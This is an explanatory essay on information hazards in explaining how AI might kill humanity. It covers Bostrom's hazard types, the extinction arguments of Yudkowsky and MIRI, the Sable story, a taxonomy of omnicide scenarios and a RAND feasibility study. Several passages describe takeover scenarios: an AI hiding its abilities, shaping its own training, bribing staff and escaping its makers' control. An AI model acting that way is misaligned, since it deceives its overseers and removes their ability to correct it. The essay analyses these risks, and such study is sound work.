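# Information hazards in saying how AI could kill humanity

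## What is an information hazard, and why does AI extinction raise one?

An information hazard is a risk of harm that comes from spreading true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in *Information Hazards* (2011), which catalogues more than thirty kinds, from the spoiled ending of a film to the design of a hydrogen bomb. One such hazard arises in the debate over whether artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity. Some researchers argue that it could, or even that it will if companies keep building more capable systems. Many listeners find this hard to picture, and their first question tends to be how AI would do it.

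When someone warns that AI could kill humanity, a sceptic may ask how exactly it would do so. The person giving the warning can reply that something far cleverer than people would find a way, but the sceptic will not accept that as an answer. If she instead describes, step by step, a method she thinks would work, she also tells the sceptic and anyone else listening how to kill a very large number of people.

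Michael Nielsen, a scientist who takes the risk of extinction from AI seriously, describes a persuasion paradox in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023). He writes that the most direct way to argue that the danger is real is to describe a concrete path to extinction, but every improvement in the description creates some of the danger. Working instructions for a cheap antimatter bomb would convince people far better than the remark that an AI might one day discover such instructions, but nobody should publish them. Nielsen had heard an AI investor complain that the "doomers" never explain in convincing detail how things will go bad. He understood the frustration but thought the vagueness was "something to celebrate and preserve".

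He is plainly right about the antimatter bomb, but that is the extreme case, a method that works and that listeners could carry out themselves. Many answers are more specific than "it would find a way" but fall short of working instructions. A speaker can name a broad category, such as an engineered pandemic, or tell a story that leaves out the important steps. Most of the disagreement is about answers like these.

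### The extinction argument, in two halves

*The Problem*, a paper by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), divides the argument that AI could kill everyone into why and how. MIRI is a non-profit that wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly every mental task. The argument about why begins with the fact that developers train modern AI systems rather than designing them piece by piece, so they cannot be sure what goals a system ends up with. A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and control, and people use up resources and might also switch the system off or build a rival to it. MIRI thinks people could die as a side effect of the AI's building projects, even if the AI did not hate them. To explain how, MIRI asks readers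 to picture, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work round the clock at ten thousand times normal speed, which comes to about two hundred years of research a week. MIRI concedes that experiments would slow such a nation down, but argues that it would still beat us for the same reason that a modern army would beat an eleventh-century one.

In this outline, MIRI names only broad classes of technology as the physical means of killing. It writes that predicting the specifics "seems impossible today".

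Joe Carlsmith's well-known version of the argument gives the sceptic even less detail about how the catastrophe would happen. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out its six premises in order to criticise them. They are that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents; that there will be strong incentives to do so; that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; that some of the misaligned ones will seek power over people; that this will grow until humanity has lost all its power; and that this loss will be an existential catastrophe, roughly one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Carlsmith names no method in any of these premises, including the fifth, where one would be needed. And since people can lose power without dying, anyone who argues for extinction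 in particular is claiming more than Carlsmith does and has more to explain.

Thorstad's own objection is to the argument for why an AI would kill humanity. He grants that power would help with a great many goals, but argues that an AI would not necessarily pursue it to the point of catastrophe, because agents have several goals at once and don't sacrifice all of them to one. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He adds that language models already show a good grasp of morality. When he told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, it still refused to consider harming people en masse.

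That last piece of evidence is weak. MIRI points out that an AI can answer an ethics test the way its developers would like without having human values, and a chatbot's refusal is little evidence of what a far more capable system would do once it could act. But Thorstad's broader demand still holds. Somebody has to show that an AI would care so little about people that it would accept their ruin in pursuit of its goals. No description of a method, however detailed, could show that. A campaigner who gave Thorstad a working recipe would therefore take on the full risk of disclosing it without answering his objection.

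### Bostrom's definition and the main types

Bostrom defines an information hazard as "a risk that arises from the dissemination or the potential dissemination of (true) information", where the information may itself cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes harms from false information, such as deaths caused by a false report that a poisonous drug is safe.

AI scenarios fit Bostrom's definition awkwardly, because nobody knows whether a story in which a superintelligence kills everyone is true. But parts of the story may be true, such as a claim that a certain weapon is physically possible or that a certain defence is weak. So a scenario can be quite wrong about AI and still carry an information hazard, because it contains something true about the world. A scenario that is entirely false carries none in Bostrom's sense, though it might do harm in some other way.

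People in the AI debate often shorten the term to "infohazard" and use it more loosely. The wiki page *Information Hazards* on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate has taken place, gives as examples a formula for easily making cold fusion in a garage, which would endanger the neighbours, and an idea that causes great mental harm to whoever has it in mind. In a 2022 post titled "Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info", Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI and a leading voice for the extinction argument, objected to using one word for both kinds. Bostrom's usage covers both, and a method of mass killing is the same kind of hazard as the cold fusion formula.

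Bostrom sorts information hazards partly by the kind of information that is passed on. In a data hazard, it is specific data, such as the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon or the combination of a safe. In an idea hazard, a general idea is dangerous even without such detail. Bostrom's historical example is the atomic bomb, where the idea of using nuclear fission might be all the guidance a suitably prepared team required. Showing that something can be done also helps others do it, because they then know that their efforts are not wasted.

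An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public. Someone who intends harm has countless methods to search through, and public discussion that keeps returning to one of them shortens the search. Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. *Spycatcher*, for example, which Bostrom considered a rather dull book, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

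With a template hazard, people pick something up by imitation, without anyone stating it. A firm copies how a rival organises itself, or an aspiring stylist reads too much trash and begins to write like it. Finally, a signaling hazard comes from what an act of communication reveals about the person behind it. Bostrom observes that some topics attract cranks, so serious academics avoid them for fear of looking like cranks themselves, and those topics may never get the best researchers. Anyone who publishes a scene-by-scene account of the end of humanity runs this risk, which gives scholars a reason to stay vague apart from any concern about helping attackers.

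Vagueness therefore protects against some of these hazards better than others. A speaker who says only "an engineered pandemic" passes on no data, but it is much harder to tell whether the phrase still does a little harm by drawing attention to the idea.

### Why the AI case is unusual

Bostrom's 2011 catalogue of information hazards has an entry called "artificial intelligence hazard", which can cause confusion. He meant a threat that comes from a program's cognitive sophistication, and he imagined a superintelligence that could communicate only through a text window and talked its way out. People are warning about that danger, and the information hazard discussed here is the separate danger that the warning itself could cause harm.

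It is fairly clear who would misuse most secrets, such as an enemy state, a burglar or a competitor. A published method of killing everyone could be used by a human attacker or, less obviously, by an AI. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, holds that the fundamental danger is the raw power superintelligence would provide and the lower barriers to dangerous technologies, and that people who dismiss the idea of a rogue AI miss this. On his view, a human with a workable method is close to the centre of the problem.

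The AI itself might also use this information, if it learns from what people have written. Bostrom's catalogue includes an "information system hazard", in which certain inputs make a non-human system behave badly. He was thinking mostly of malfunctions and cyberattacks, but the description fits this case too. A superintelligence would presumably gain little from human suggestions, since it could think of better methods unaided, but this is less clear for a weaker system.

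Nielsen's earlier essay gives another reason to doubt that a detailed answer is worth the risk. He says that, by definition, no route to extinction that people can describe in detail requires superhuman intelligence. If so, a fully worked-out method is poor evidence about what a superintelligence would do, and a human attacker could use it. I think many readers will find "by definition" too strong, because people can describe plans that they could never execute. A plan might depend on thousands of perfectly coordinated steps that only a superintelligence could manage. But in that case a sceptic will doubt the coordination, and more detail about the weapon won't help.

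The people who warn about AI extinction are also the most likely to spread the idea. Unlike the guardians of a weapon design, who want as few people as possible to see it, campaigners against extinction want the whole world to listen. Bostrom raised this problem for the study of existential risk in general. He wrote that such work might do more harm than good, because a person who has a good idea will be tempted to share it, and because the more closely defenders study their greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy. He expressed a hope, not a finding, that the research reduces risk on balance, writing that "one likes to believe" it does.

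Nielsen's reason for hope is that a strong argument that something is dangerous changes what people do. For example, a better understanding of climate change helped drive investment in renewable energy. A convincing warning about AI could therefore raise the risk if some people copy what it describes, and lower it if others act to prevent the danger. Neither Bostrom nor Nielsen tries to estimate the size of these two effects, and much of the disagreement over how much to say rests on guesses about them.

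### Not knowing, not specifying and withholding

Someone who declines to say how AI would kill everyone often has no secret to keep, though people may assume he is hiding something terrible.

Many of the people who make the extinction argument say they don't know how AI would kill everyone. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that this does little damage to their case. Its example is Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human player. Predicting Stockfish's moves would take someone as good as Stockfish, but anybody can predict that it will win. According to Steven Adler's review, the book calls the particular steps a "hard call" and the endpoint an "easy call", just as one can predict that an ice cube in a cup of water will melt without predicting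 what the individual molecules will do.

The analogy has some merit, but people are confident about Stockfish because they have repeatedly watched chess programs beat humans, and because chess has two sides trying to defeat each other. There is no such record for a superintelligence, and Thorstad questions whether there would be a contest at all. Critics also complain that a prediction with no steps in it cannot be tested. Whether or not they are right, someone who makes such a prediction poses no information hazard about methods, because they have no method to reveal.

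Not specifying is a separate case, in which the speaker could offer an example and doesn't. In April 2023, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, found it hard to imagine remotely plausible ways for AI to cause extinction. In the thread *All AGI safety questions welcome especially basic ones*, the reader suggested that public communication should be more concrete about mechanisms. One participant answered, "Infohazards kinda, but mostly it's just that I haven't gotten around to it yet." The reply is unusually candid, and the same is probably true of other people who haven't given examples. A speaker may also have a tactical reason, expecting the audience to find flaws in any example he gives and think it has refuted the whole argument.

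Strictly speaking, withholding means that someone has a particular method in mind, believes it would work, and keeps it back because it is dangerous. Only then does the information hazard fully explain the silence. One way to tell the cases apart is to imagine the same question asked in private by someone the speaker trusts completely. Someone who was withholding a method would now describe it. Someone who had merely not specified one would sketch an example, perhaps a poor one, and someone who did not know would still have nothing to say. A speaker can be in more than one of these positions. For instance, she might know of a method that human attackers could use but have no idea what a superintelligence would choose.

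From the outside, all of them can sound alike, and a claim to be withholding information is easy to make and hard to check. It can also flatter the person who makes it. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on the status that insiders gain from access to secrets, and thinks outsiders often have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on confidentiality. Even an honest claim carries a risk, because an adversary who learns that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is worth looking for.

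## How do writers answer "how exactly would AI kill us"?

### Reasons for staying vague

Daniel Kokotajlo, who has worked at OpenAI, wrote the "Infohazards kinda" reply in the April 2023 forum thread. He said he had meant to write a concrete story two years earlier and never finished it. He proposed a group video call instead, which would be easier than a post and would show him what people found plausible, since he had no idea. Several readers asked to join. In 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that humanity may or may not survive, so his 2023 account of an unfinished story looks accurate.

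Ian Turner, who replied to the same question, mentioned Yudkowsky's suggestion of nanotechnology and said he could think of other possibilities but would not share them because he considered them infohazards. He gave no other reason for withholding them. A computational physicist who writes as titotal asked how a scenario could be an infohazard unless a human could carry it out. Turner answered that people could, at least hypothetically, carry out the plans he had in mind.

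titotal's question shows how far this reason reaches. Fear of helping attackers can justify silence about plans that people could execute. It does much less for plans that only a superintelligence could manage, so a writer who insists that an AI would use means far beyond ours needs some other reason for saying nothing.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence would find a better method than any they could suggest, and they compare it with the chess engine Stockfish to make this point. This is a reason to warn readers that the real method would differ from any example, but not a reason to refuse to give one. Both have given examples.

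A forum user with the name harfe worried more about what listeners would do with an example once they had it. If a story has the AI hacking into servers, people may think that perfectly secure software would solve the problem, when the AI could earn money and buy servers instead. harfe also thought that the exact method mattered little in practice. Nobody should build an AI that is smarter than all of humanity and wants everyone dead, whatever weapon it would choose. titotal disagreed, and held that anyone who wants to convince people of the danger has to give them a realistic scenario. (Whether such scenarios do convince people is a separate question.)

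Turner's reason is the only one of these that rules out publishing any example. Under the others, a writer can still give one with a warning, as the best-known answers do.

### Yudkowsky's lower bound

Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" (2022) lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, will kill everyone. The second item gives his "lower-bound model" of how this would happen, in which an AI with internet access gets unsuspecting people to help it build microscopic machines that spread around the world and kill everybody at about the same moment.

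A lower bound is a claim that the AI could do at least this much. If the example would work, then any AI clever enough to carry it out could kill everyone, though it might use a better plan that looks nothing like the example. But the argument depends on the example being feasible. If nobody could ever build the machines it describes, the example sets no lower bound, and the person making the argument has to find another example or go back to arguing in general terms.

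Yudkowsky defends the feasibility of his scenario by citing earlier work on what physics permits. He also says that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold without a computer the size of a planet, and that this objection has become less common since AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. He is right that those critics were wrong. But AlphaFold 2 learned from a large collection of protein structures that scientists had determined by experiment, and nobody has a comparable collection for machines that don't exist yet.

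In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, titotal (September 2023) examined the example in detail, explaining the technology Yudkowsky had in mind, how far researchers had got with it, what had made it so difficult and how much machine learning might speed it up. He described himself as a physicist who works on simulations at this scale and understands most of the subject but isn't an expert in it, and a professor at the University of Nottingham helped him with the experimental side. In the discussion that followed, he said that such machines might be impossible, impractical or disappointing, and that developing them would take a long time even with AGI.

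Much of the trouble came from Yudkowsky's name for his machines, "diamondoid bacteria". titotal found no use of the phrase on the internet before a tweet of September 2021, and guessed that Yudkowsky had invented it as poetic licence, to make the machines feel more real. titotal thought inventing such terms was very unwise, because they sound like established science but aren't. Yudkowsky later replied that he had mostly changed his wording, because the old term made people panic about the lack of any known way to build the machines. *Grey goo is unlikely*, another technical rebuttal, quotes the same passage of "AGI Ruin" and objects to the chemistry. It argues that a machine able to handle atoms in this way would have to be something very like an enzyme, which living cells already have.

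The phrase and the chemistry don't settle whether AI could kill everyone. When a reader dismissed his evidence as beside the point, titotal replied that he had investigated only one proposed method and had never claimed to debunk AI risk as a whole.

*All of kokotajlod's Comments + Replies*, a record of Kokotajlo's forum posts, contains his side of the argument. He thought titotal had missed the main point. He argued that Yudkowsky was an amateur making a first guess at how to build nanotechnology, and that the failure of that guess is very little evidence about what a million superintelligences could do in a year. He expected them to produce many marvels, and thought Yudkowsky would also have been wrong if asked beforehand to sketch how any one of those marvels worked. But titotal doubted that a million superintelligences would exist in his lifetime. If they did, he expected them to have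 different goals, so that some would betray the rest. He also thought that building the laboratories and equipment could easily take more than a year on its own.

Kokotajlo then asked whether titotal would have minded if Yudkowsky had just said "some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing". titotal replied that he would vastly prefer that, because it would describe Yudkowsky's belief accurately and without misleading scientific terms. So the example's most thorough critic, who had earlier asked for realistic scenarios, preferred a vaguer one to one with details that nobody could support.

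Kokotajlo is right that refuting one example does not refute the case for extinction. But the argument he offers instead depends on assumptions about how many superintelligences there will be and how well they will cooperate, which sceptics doubt. Someone whose confidence came mainly from the nanotechnology example ought to be less confident after reading titotal. Nobody knows how to build the machine in that example, which makes the example hard to believe but also a fairly mild information hazard, since a human attacker can't use it.

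### One story about an AI named Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book argues the case in general terms in Part I, then tells a single story in Part II about Sable, an AI newly trained by an imaginary company called Galvanic. Sable runs on 200,000 chips at once and in sixteen hours does as much thinking as a person would in fourteen thousand years. When Galvanic sets it mathematics problems, it could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, but holds back because the proof would attract attention. It influences its own training and makes use of other versions of itself, and the story eventually reaches a global pandemic.

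On the book's website, in *Why did you pick this setup?*, they say they chose the story because it was plausible and easy to write. Every detail in a story about the future could be wrong, so they started as close to the present as they could, which left fewer futuristic details to make up. They do not claim that events like these will happen soon. They add that the true course of events, even if they somehow knew it, might make a poor illustration. Someone describing the present to a listener in 1925, when most people had never driven a car or seen a refrigerator, would have to change the listener's whole picture of the world before getting to social media or obesity. They call their own story "more plausible, and thus less realistic".

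*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* says the story was made especially slow because a faster version would have seemed less believable. It calls it entirely possible that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, which would have let the story skip two chapters and go straight to superintelligence.

According to the book's *Resources › Part II* page, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the story's ending as they did because it is their "actual best guess" about what is physically possible. They picked other parts of the story for ease of reading, and someone who reads the book without the website may find it hard to tell which parts are meant as real estimates.

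They warn readers not to rely on the details because each added detail makes a story less likely to come true, even if it makes the story more vivid. If a story has ten important details, and each is 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance that the whole story comes true is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent. Such a story can still serve as an illustration, but a reader may take its vividness as a sign that the events are probable, or a critic may take one unlikely detail as a sign that the conclusion is wrong.

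Yudkowsky and Soares say that ten stories, or a hundred, would be more convincing than one because they would show many different paths to ruin, but they did not have the time or space to write that many. They suggest that readers who remain unpersuaded write an equally detailed story in which things go well, and report that such stories tend to make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak.

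That is a good exercise, but it doesn't replace the hundred stories. A single story can show that one route to extinction is coherent, but Yudkowsky and Soares need the stronger claim that nearly all routes end there. Even a hundred stories would be weak support if the same two people wrote them all. They seem to accept this, since they say their case rests on the arguments in Part I and not on the details of the story. A reader who asks how AI would kill us therefore gets an illustration, and has to look for the evidence in the argument about why it would.

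In 2026 AI in Context, the video channel of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, retold the story in a 40-minute video that also covered the book's main arguments. Its published list of changes, *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives two reasons for most of them, simplifying the story and making Sable more like the AI systems that people already use. To simplify the story, the video drops some plot points, such as the several waves of the book's pandemic. The book's Sable reasons in strings of numbers that no human can read, as one mind spread over all of its chips, while the video's Sable reasons in ordinary language tokens, the fragments of text that today's models work with, and runs as many separate copies. AI in Context says that it isn't criticising the book, and that it wanted to show that more capable versions of existing technology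 might be dangerous enough.

All eight changes on the list concern how Sable thinks and trains, or which versions of itself it uses, not how people die. The story still works when much of how Sable operates is changed, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that the details are not essential. The story also suggests a way to be concrete at little risk. Most of what a sceptic learns from it is about how an AI might hide its abilities and escape its makers' control, which is of little use to someone who wants to commit mass murder.

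### Clippy, Clymer and AI 2027

Sable is one of many stories of its kind. *AI Risk Concrete Stories*, a LessWrong page by Dakara and Pfau, defines them as narratives that illustrate possible AI catastrophes, often to make an abstract risk more tangible. The stories near the top of its list include "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World" by Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, and "How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years" by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer. Readers usually call Gwern's story "Clippy", after the animated paperclip that used to offer help in Microsoft Office.

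Gwern's and Clymer's titles shift the emphasis from killing to takeover, which is a broader subject and comes first. A reader who accepts the takeover will need little persuading about the killing, since an AI that controls the world's armies, factories and laboratories has many ways to kill people.

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, is closer to a forecast. According to Critch and Tsimerman's *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it tries to predict the next few years of AI development in detail, reaching a decision point near the end of 2027 after which humanity may or may not die out. Its dates make it easier to check than the Sable scenario, because readers can compare the early months with what happens, though only for the development of AI. If the early predictions turn out well, readers have some reason to trust the forecasters about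 the speed of progress, but less reason to trust them about how an AI would kill people, which depends more on biology and warfare than on computing.

Kokotajlo, who helped write one of the best-known extinction scenarios, uses "doom" for outcomes about as bad as extinction, or worse. In one forum post, he wrote that he thought literal extinction unlikely because he expected a small minority of AIs to care about humans.

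### Sorting the routes by who intends them

Sceptics were not the only people who asked for specifics. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Ng, two prominent AI researchers, jointly called for people to spell out the concrete risks from AI, including extinction. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at Toronto, wrote their taxonomy for people who hear that AI might end humanity and ask "But how?"

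Critch and Tsimerman also have a social reason for describing how AI could kill us. Preventing a catastrophe takes some common knowledge that it could happen. Even if everyone privately sees that such scenarios make sense, bringing them up can seem fantastical or aberrant. This is close to Bostrom's signaling hazard, in which discussing a topic makes a person look like a crank. Critch and Tsimerman hope to make the subject easier to raise by raising it themselves in an academic format.

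They sort omnicides, events that kill all or almost all humans, by intent. If nobody intended to kill, the omnicide is unintentional. Otherwise, they classify it by whether the intention belonged to a state, an institution such as a company, an individual or small group, or an AI. A scenario that fits more than one category goes into the first one it matches. They count an omnicide as intentional even if the killer meant only some of the victims to die, following the way homicide law treats a murderer who also kills bystanders.

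They tell a short story for each category. In the unintentional story, robots take over the economy and win legal rights, solar panels and other infrastructure for machines replace farmland, and most people starve. In the story about states, countries program their drone fleets to retaliate automatically, and one border violation sets off the next until humanity is destroyed. In the story about institutions, a robotics company at war with its own government releases an engineered pandemic after keeping a vaccine for its staff. In the story about individuals, terrorists rehearse their attack in a simulated world until it works. In the last story, a social media AI gets hold of a more general system with the help of a bribed and frightened employee. The two AIs announce that they have taken over, and some humans side with them in a global war. Years later, the AIs kill the survivors because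 they no longer need them.

This answer covers politics and motives well but gives little detail about means. The story about terrorists never describes the attack. The attackers practise in simulation until they have worked out all the potential problems, and then most or all of humanity dies. Sceptics doubt that anyone could work out all the problems, and the story does not show how the attackers do it. Critch and Tsimerman list several things they chose to leave out. They left out solutions because these raise political questions about who should hold the power to prevent an omnicide. They also left out extinction through falling birth rates, which would be slower, and they apologise in case that was a mistake. Their list does not include weapons, and they do not mention information hazards, so it is unclear whether they withheld technical detail on purpose or had none.

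Critch and Tsimerman's five categories are exhaustive, as they say, but only because of how the two questions divide the possibilities, since either someone meant to kill or nobody did. Being exhaustive doesn't show that any category contains a likely scenario, and Critch and Tsimerman present their scenarios only as possibilities. Most of the categories also aren't about misaligned AI in the sense of the extinction argument, because in three of the five, humans intend the killing. Only the last directly answers how an AI with goals of its own would kill everyone, though the first may partly answer it.

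Covering a wider range of scenarios can persuade more readers, since someone who cannot believe in a scheming AI may easily believe in an arms race that gets out of hand, and readers can't learn how to build a weapon from either scenario.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) offers a different classification with a more practical aim. It covers six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. For each, it traces the steps from the first hazard to the eventual harm, so that people can see where they might intervene. Helping people intervene is a better reason for giving detail than answering sceptics is, because it settles how much detail to give. A defender needs to know where something could stop the chain, such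 as a safety check before a company releases a model, but seldom needs to know how the weapon works.

### RAND's feasibility study

How hard the question is to answer depends on what "kill us" means. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) notes that some people who quote a p(doom), a best guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe, mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation known for its cold war work on nuclear strategy, used the strictest meaning when he set out with an engineer and a mathematician to see whether AI could kill every human.

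Vermeer describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and his colleagues hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They tried to disprove this by working out how an AI might use nuclear war, pathogens or climate change to kill everyone. They considered only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would want to. Thorstad's objection, by contrast, is mainly about what an AI would want.

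Nuclear war appeared the least likely to kill everyone. Even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, Vermeer writes, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave some people alive. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

He and his colleagues did think a pandemic could plausibly cause extinction, though this would be very hard to achieve. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. They concluded that designers could probably bring a pathogen's lethality close to 100 per cent, but that an AI would then have to reach the communities that had cut themselves off. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, since people would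 move to wherever they could still live. They thought deliberate heating on a far greater scale could make the whole planet uninhabitable, if an AI could arrange it without international monitors noticing.

Vermeer thinks an AI could cause human extinction only if it met four conditions. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going after human society had collapsed. He also thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI that meets all four, perhaps unintentionally.

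News reports did not always keep that balance. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summed up RAND's report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, as finding that AI was currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own. Vermeer's own summary is that wiping out humanity would be very hard for AI but is "not completely out of the realm of possibility". The researchers began by doubting that anyone could describe such a scenario, so this concession is better evidence than a campaigner's scenario.

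He names no pathogens or substances and doesn't explain why. His case against nuclear extinction rests on the number of warheads and a comparison with a known event, so anyone can check it for mistakes. He gives no argument for his claim that designers could probably make a pandemic almost completely lethal, so readers have to take it on trust. Naming the pathogens would hardly be a sensible remedy, but a sceptic could reasonably accept the nuclear argument and remain unconvinced by the pandemic claim.

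Some critics thought RAND had overstated how hard it would be for AI to cause human extinction. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* is a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns for awareness of such risks. In the discussion beneath it, a defender of the reply argues that humans would lose control first, and that an AI already ruling the world could take billions of years to kill the last survivors. On this view, isolated communities, which RAND saw as a major obstacle to extinction, would matter much less.

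This criticism is fair, because the study mostly imagines a hidden AI attacking a world that people still govern. A defender of RAND could reply that control would not make any particular weapon more powerful, and Vermeer and his colleagues deliberately considered only means of extinction. But the criticism mostly changes the question. Instead of explaining how an AI would kill the last few thousand people, its supporters now have to explain how an AI would come to rule the world, and a sceptic can ask for the details of that too.

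The study also barely affects Yudkowsky's argument. Vermeer mentions the claim that a superintelligence would use novel technology, but he and his colleagues examined three threats that people already understand. If they are right about those threats, an AI with only human ideas would find it very difficult to kill everyone. They did not estimate how much easier it would be for an AI with better ideas.

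### The techniques side by side

| Technique | Example | What readers learn about the method | Stated reason for leaving things out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding | Turner's forum reply, 2023 | Nothing | People could carry out the plans |
| Putting it off | Kokotajlo's forum reply, 2023 | Nothing | Mostly had not got round to it; some concern about hazards |
| Lower bound | Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" | A type of technology and a rough order of events | The example is only a minimum |
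| One story | Sable | A full plot, with a pandemic; most detail on the AI | Fewer details to get wrong; no room for more stories |
| Retelling | AI in Context's video | A shorter version of the same plot | Simplicity; closeness to current AI |
| Taxonomy | Critch and Tsimerman | Who would intend the killing; the means only broadly, or not at all | Solutions raise political questions; no reason given for leaving out weapons |
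| Feasibility study | Vermeer and his RAND colleagues | Three broad threats and how likely each is to succeed | None in Vermeer's article |

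## Can naming a method do harm without the details?

To kill a great many people, someone needs a motive, the idea of a method, the knowledge to carry it out, the materials, and enough practical skill to make it work. An essay about AI can't provide the materials, and it provides little practical skill, which people mostly get by doing the work. It can provide the idea and, if it goes into detail, some of the knowledge. It might also strengthen the motive by making a plan that had seemed hopeless look worth trying.

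Naming a category of attack, such as an engineered pandemic, without giving details mostly affects which method an attacker chooses and whether he tries at all, while technical detail affects whether he succeeds. How much harm the name alone does depends on whether would-be mass killers have lacked ideas or ability.

The groups that have tried to make weapons of mass destruction have been held back by a lack of ability. Peter Bergen, a national security analyst, reviews their record in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal about terrorism. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with tens of thousands of followers and hundreds of millions of dollars, recruited scientists and made a nerve agent. When it attacked the crowded Tokyo subway in 1995, it killed 13 people. Islamic State had some 30,000 fighters and at one point ruled more people than live in New York City, but it never got beyond fairly crude chemical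 weapons. Bergen concludes that the barriers to entry were too high. According to Bain and Cirincione (2006), in *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism*, Milton Leitenberg, an expert on biological weapons, similarly thought that officials had credited terrorists with abilities that only states possessed.

One more article mentioning chemical weapons would have made no difference to Aum Shinrikyo. But a list of groups that tried includes only groups that already had the idea, so it can't show how many capable people never thought of it. In a reply quoted in a collection of notes on information hazards by the charity incubator Nonlinear, the biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis argues that the first insight may sometimes be harder than all the steps that follow it. He adds that a typical terrorist "is no mastermind" and could miss something that looks obvious to an intelligent writer, yet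 pick it up if somebody points it out.

Attackers seem to be conservative in their choice of weapons. Bergen cites researchers who find that terrorists favour accessible, reliable technology, and he compares two American attacks to show why. A gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people in Orlando in 2016. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five, although the FBI concluded that one of the country's leading biological weapons researchers sent them. If most attackers stick to guns because guns work, publicity about other weapons could matter by changing their minds.

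### The al-Qaeda memo

The most quoted evidence that a warning can give an enemy the idea for a weapon is a memo of 15 April 1999 from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, to Mohammed Atef, al-Qaeda's military commander. According to an extract from one of Bergen's books on the website 911plus, al-Zawahiri noted that the enemy had been thinking about chemical and biological weapons since before the First World War. Despite the danger of these weapons, he wrote, al-Qaeda had noticed them only after "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly worrying in public about how simple they were to make from common materials.

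The document is almost certainly genuine. Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, paid $1,100 in Kabul for two computers that a thief had taken from al-Qaeda's central office the night before the city fell in November 2001. ArtsJournal (2004) quotes his account, in which the desktop had mostly been al-Zawahiri's and held nearly a thousand text documents. The *Journal* reported that American officials had confirmed the files were authentic, according to Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files*.

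It is less certain whether al-Zawahiri was right about his own group's history. Chris Bakerlee and Tessa Alexanian give the memo as their first example of harm in *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (2024), which advises people new to biosecurity, the field that tries to prevent biological attacks and accidents. They write that al-Qaeda only became aware of biological weapons "and began pursuing" them because of its enemies' warnings. The extract supports only the first half of that claim. Al-Zawahiri was explaining how the group came to notice these weapons, which it could have done without deciding to build them.

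He may also have had a reason to put it this way, since the enemy's fear is a good argument for a weapons programme and al-Zawahiri, according to Harmouch (2026), oversaw al-Qaeda's nuclear and biological work. Harmouch traces that work to a longstanding ambition, and reports that the leaders regarded getting such weapons as an obligation years before 2001. Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* dates the biological programme to around 1999, which fits the memo, but suggests that frustration with a stalled nuclear effort may have prompted it. These accounts are compatible, because a group that already wanted some weapon of mass destruction could have learned from its enemies which kind to try next. The memo is fair evidence of that effect on al-Qaeda's choice of weapon, but poor evidence that the group would otherwise have left such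 weapons alone, since the subject was hardly a secret.

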